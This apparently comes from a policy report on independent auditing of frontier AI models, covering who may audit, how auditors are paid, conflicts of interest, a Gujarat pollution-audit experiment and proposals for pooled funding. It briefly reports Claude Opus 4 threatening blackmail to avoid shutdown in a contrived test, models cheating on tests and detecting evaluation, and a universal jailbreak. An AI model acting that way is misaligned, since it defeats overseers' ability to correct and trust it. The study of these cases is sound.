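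The accounts of the call don't explain who counts as a qualified expert, who chooses the experts, how long they get, or whether they see the model before release. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the Élysée's announcement has no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the call's contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

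Some of the same leaders had asked for more in September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a statement from 22 leaders, launched by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, that calls for mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The leaders also ask UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement isn't binding either. It may use the word "mandatory" because no company was asked to sign it.

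### Who chooses the method

None of these texts contains a complete audit procedure. They differ in how much of the procedure they leave others to decide, and in who decides it.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who decides how to do the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The auditor, within "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Working groups, which have yet to write the standards |
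| Virginia HB 797 | Law that orders a study | Nobody yet |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with binding law | The evaluator picks the tests, within the code's rules on rigour, access and time |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company and whoever it hires |
| Paris call | Voluntary | The signatories, in a framework they have promised to create |

The phrase in the Illinois Act is less definite than it sounds, because accountants' generally accepted auditing standards, like ISAE 3000, don't explain how to test a model. For that, an Illinois auditor has to rely on "best practices". One firm might take this to mean the EU code's 20 business days and access to a version of the model without safeguards, while another might spend a week reading the developer's documents.

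There is a case for leaving the method open. A method written into law in July 2026 would already be out of date, and the loose wording lets auditors adopt better ones without waiting for an amendment. It would also let an auditor in Illinois follow the standards from California's working groups, if those are ready by 2028. The Act does at least require auditors to publish what they did, subject to redactions.

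## Who can credibly audit, and who should pay them

The Illinois Act lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor, which could be a non-profit evaluator, a commercial firm, an accounting firm or a group of academics. Some governments also have institutes that test models. Each of these organizations has some of what a good auditor needs, but also a reason to be lenient with the developer.

### Five kinds of auditor

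| Type and example | Technical skill | Access | Capacity | Who can hold it to account | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator (METR) | High, especially on the risk of losing control of AI agents | Similar to an employee's at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | Donors and readers; it has no licence to lose | It needs companies to keep letting it in |
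| Commercial firm (Accenture's Faculty) | A specialist AI business | More limited than METR's at Anthropic in mid-October 2026 | Backed by a very large company | Its client, under the contract | Anthropic pays it, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| Accounting or certification firm (Schellman) | Strong on records and controls; the profession has less practice with model behaviour | Documents, records and staff interviews | An established workforce | Accreditors and professional bodies | Clients choose and pay it |
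| Public institute (UK AISI) | High; its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 | Models that developers agree to provide | Depends on the public budget | Ministers and parliament | Its government may want the AI industry to grow |
| Academics (a Northeastern University team) | Varies by field | Whatever the company grants | Many students, little computing power | Their university and other researchers | The company may fund the study |

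METR has the deepest access of any outside evaluator, but it is tiny compared with the companies it assesses. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania, who considers the whole field "not robust enough right now". Small organisations also have to protect valuable secrets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

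A commercial firm can raise money from investors and grow faster. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But its investors will expect a return, and a testing firm that needs to grow has a reason to avoid upsetting potential customers.

Certifiers have the clearest legal accountability, because an accreditor can penalise one that breaks the rules on consulting or impartiality. But those rules don't give a certifier's staff the skill to find a hidden flaw in a frontier model. Brundage's proposed "dream teams" would address this by combining an audit firm with technical specialists.

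Public institutes don't need to win next year's contract, and at least one has publicly criticised its own field. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which UK AISI complained that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed his affair and his plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Much of the press coverage didn't mention that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had kept closing off the model's other options. UK AISI also funds METR, so its criticism is a sign that funding part of the field hasn't stopped it from criticising the field.

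However, an institute answers to politicians. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of independent evaluations with blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC reports that he is unwilling to slow the industry's growth. A US agency might find it hard to publish results that gave a strong reason to delay a release.

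Academics may also take money from the companies they audit, even though they can seem neutral. In 2020 the hiring-software company Pymetrics paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit its algorithm. They found that it selected roughly equal proportions of men and women and of different racial groups. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) points out that the audit didn't establish whether the algorithm picked the best candidates.

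Universities also lack computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. This matters less for auditors, who need to examine a model, not train one. Speed is a bigger problem, since an academic project can take years and a developer may offer an evaluator five days. Universities could still supply people. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

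### How evaluators pay for their work

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

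In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR's funding has clearly grown a lot, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a commitment may cover several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single philanthropic initiative in October 2024. That is more than METR's total contributions that year, so some of the money must have been for later years.

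METR accepts free model use from developers, which can be worth a lot. For example, it used $400,000 of OpenAI's credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Credits are less of a temptation than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, and it could now probably afford to buy more of its own computing. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair market rates, at least until the field develops a better system. It won't accept a fee that depends on the outcome, or a separate grant or investment from a company it expects to evaluate.

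These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but they don't stop auditors from hoping for more work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Donations avoid this problem but create a milder one, because a donor who cares mainly about catastrophes may not fund checks on whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

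Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by the urgency of the work.

### Dependence that involves no fee

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have a financial reason to avoid annoying them. Barnes admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as an example. Several developers also let METR use their models for research outside its evaluations. If a developer withdrew that access, METR could publish less about the newest models, and donors might have less reason to support it.

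Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, which would make evaluators' work harder.

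People also move between AI labs and evaluators. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before leaving in 2022 and founding METR. She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so having worked at a lab doesn't prove that an evaluator sympathizes with it. The hope of a future job at a lab may influence an evaluator more, because a harsh report could ruin the chance of getting it.

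*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees may also own shares they can't sell yet. If an evaluator holds $1 million of a developer's shares and a critical report would cut their value by 5 per cent, publishing it would cost the evaluator $50,000. Apollo's rule of keeping such people off the evaluation is right, but in a small field it can exclude the person who best understands the company's systems.

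Social dependence is the hardest kind to regulate. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post by a self-described member of the AI safety community, places Apollo, METR and UK AISI in one social cluster and argues that their work has ended up helping AI companies. Friends can share assumptions without being dishonest. If everyone on an audit worries about a model escaping control, they may spend too little time on ordinary fraud. The post is also evidence that members of this community criticise each other, as UK AISI did. Adding an assessor from outside the community would be a simple precaution.

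### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire auditors who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

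Some auditors were presumably making up numbers, since a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements. The existing rules nonetheless looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

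The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. According to a summary by 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, 233 of them entered the new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
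- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very low number would have attracted attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points.

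Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new one, so their honesty depended on the arrangement as well as their character. Average pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

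Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may achieve little if the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat had all three before the experiment, and more than a quarter of the audits were still false. A register of qualified AI auditors could fail the same way.

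Several differences make the rest harder to copy. A factory's emissions are a physical quantity with a legal limit, so a second team can measure them again and check whether the auditor's number was about right. Two honest teams can disagree much more about a model, as the institutes in Singapore and South Korea did when they ran the same scenarios. So a large gap between an AI audit and its backcheck would be a reason to investigate the methods before accusing anyone. The second team would also need the exact version of the model that the first team tested.

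There are also far fewer AI audits. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who files five false reports has a 67 per cent chance of at least one being checked (1 − 0.8⁵). An auditor who files a single false report about a frontier developer has only a 20 per cent chance of being checked. Because there are so few frontier developers, a funder could afford to backcheck every audit, at least in part.

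Random assignment would also have to be limited to auditors qualified for the particular risk, since a biologist and a specialist in monitoring software are not interchangeable. For some risks, there may be only two or three qualified auditors.

The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that punished plants. Under a voluntary AI scheme, better payment rules might make audit reports more honest without making any model safer, because developers could ignore the findings.

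Finally, the experiment reduced dishonesty, but many errors in AI audits are honest mistakes. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), says that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when someone is evaluating them. Even an auditor with no conflict of interest could therefore misjudge a model.

### After Enron, companies still chose their auditors

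The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning even more from it as a consultant. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

The US responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentive this creates.

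Two proposals for AI would change it.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. They model the proposal on TÜV, the German inspection system. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. It grew into a system that now covers cars and medical devices.

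It would work like this:

1. Each developer contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent. A company that spends $40 billion would pay $20 million. Philanthropists could add to the fund.

2. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It sets the minimum qualifications for assessors and approves a range of methods.

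3. The fund chooses an assessor for each developer and pays it.

4. After a set period, the assessor moves to a different developer.

5. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

These amounts seem large enough to fund audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so $20 million might pay for up to 20. Pooling also weakens each company's influence over assessors. If five developers contribute equally and one leaves, the fund loses a fifth of its income, while an assessor that the company paid directly might lose all its income.

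But the developers could still jointly pressure the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money. If its members all thought the assessors too strict, they could reduce their payments, and the non-profit would know this when it chose the next assessors. The proposal would be stronger if a law fixed the contributions. The boiler owners of 1865 also had more reason to want strict inspections than AI developers do, since an explosion would wreck their own property.

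The fund also can't guarantee that assessors get the access they need. Koivula and Tlaie say this access must be sufficient, but paying an assessor doesn't oblige the developer to provide it.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, gives this role to the US government. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that developers either test their own models or choose the firms that do. They compare this with cars and toys, where buyers wouldn't accept the manufacturer's word.

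Under their plan, developers that opt in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign one to each job, and the developer would have to accept the firm assigned. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market, which matters because so few organisations can do the work.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors to agency testing because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Private auditors would keep some distance from politics. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure. An administration that wanted lenient audits could get them by influencing which firms got accreditation, without changing any reports. Garcia and Siegel Singh think Congress needs to protect the government's role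 in overseeing private auditors, so the outcome would depend heavily on how Congress wrote the law.

The other weak point is that joining is voluntary. A careful developer might join to show that it has nothing to hide, while a careless one could stay out. The scheme would have little effect unless customers or insurers treated staying out as a bad sign.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who assigns the auditor | Who can dismiss it | Status |
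|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic, under the contract | Announced in September 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic has supplied free model use | Anthropic and METR agree | Presumably either side can end it | Under way since October 2026 |
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | The researchers, at random | Not the plant | Completed two-year trial |
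| Pooled fund | Developers, perhaps with philanthropists | The fund | Presumably the fund | Proposal |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Presumably the clearinghouse | Proposal |

AI developers have adopted neither the fund nor the clearinghouse. In October 2026, CNBC still listed how to pay evaluators as one of the industry's unanswered questions. Anthropic says it wants pooled or government funding in the long term, but it hasn't committed to the fund or the clearinghouse.

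Two other ideas are further along politically, though neither is in force. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises US brokers. The same month, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would give independent verification organisations a key role. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that the bill would turn verification into a field of its own and move expertise out of the developers. That would ease the shortage of auditors, but it wouldn't settle who assigns them.

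### Building a profession

Some auditors have tried to set rules for themselves. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors launched in December 2023 with plans for a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme. Its founders include Rumman Chowdhury and BABL AI's Shea Brown. Brown told Semafor that people working on standards tend to overlook the auditors, who have very different backgrounds and "need to be professionals".

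One of the association's most important principles is that auditors answer only to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the companies they examine. This is difficult for the association because some of its founders run audit firms, and the audited company is often the client. A code could ban auditors from consulting for the companies they audit or owning shares in them, but banning all financial ties would require someone else to pay the fee. The association would need something like the pooled fund to meet this principle.

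Training is an easier place to start. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which studied AI accountability, called for more investment in teaching the skills auditors need. It also recognised that independent evaluation may depend on the law, and suggested that auditors might need to be liable for bad work and that evaluators might need legal protection.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

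Protection matters most for researchers who have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, so the company can't choose them, pay them or edit their reports. It can still close their accounts or threaten to sue, because testing a model's safety often means doing things that the company's terms of use forbid. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, for example, has worked on attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data or that steal parts of a commercial model, and a criminal might use the same methods.

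Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports wide support for "safe harbors" at the workshop where Chowdhury criticised companies for grading themselves. Safe harbors are company policies or laws that would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed conditions, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Software companies already offer similar protection to people who look for security flaws, and some pay rewards for what they find. In 2024 the workshop's organisers saw no equivalent system for general-purpose AI.

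A safe harbour wouldn't give researchers access to internal records or unreleased models, so it can't replace an audit. But it would be cheap, and it would let outsiders check some of an auditor's conclusions. For example, if an auditor reported that a model refused dangerous biology requests and a graduate student then found an easy way around the refusals, the student could publish the finding without first asking a lawyer.
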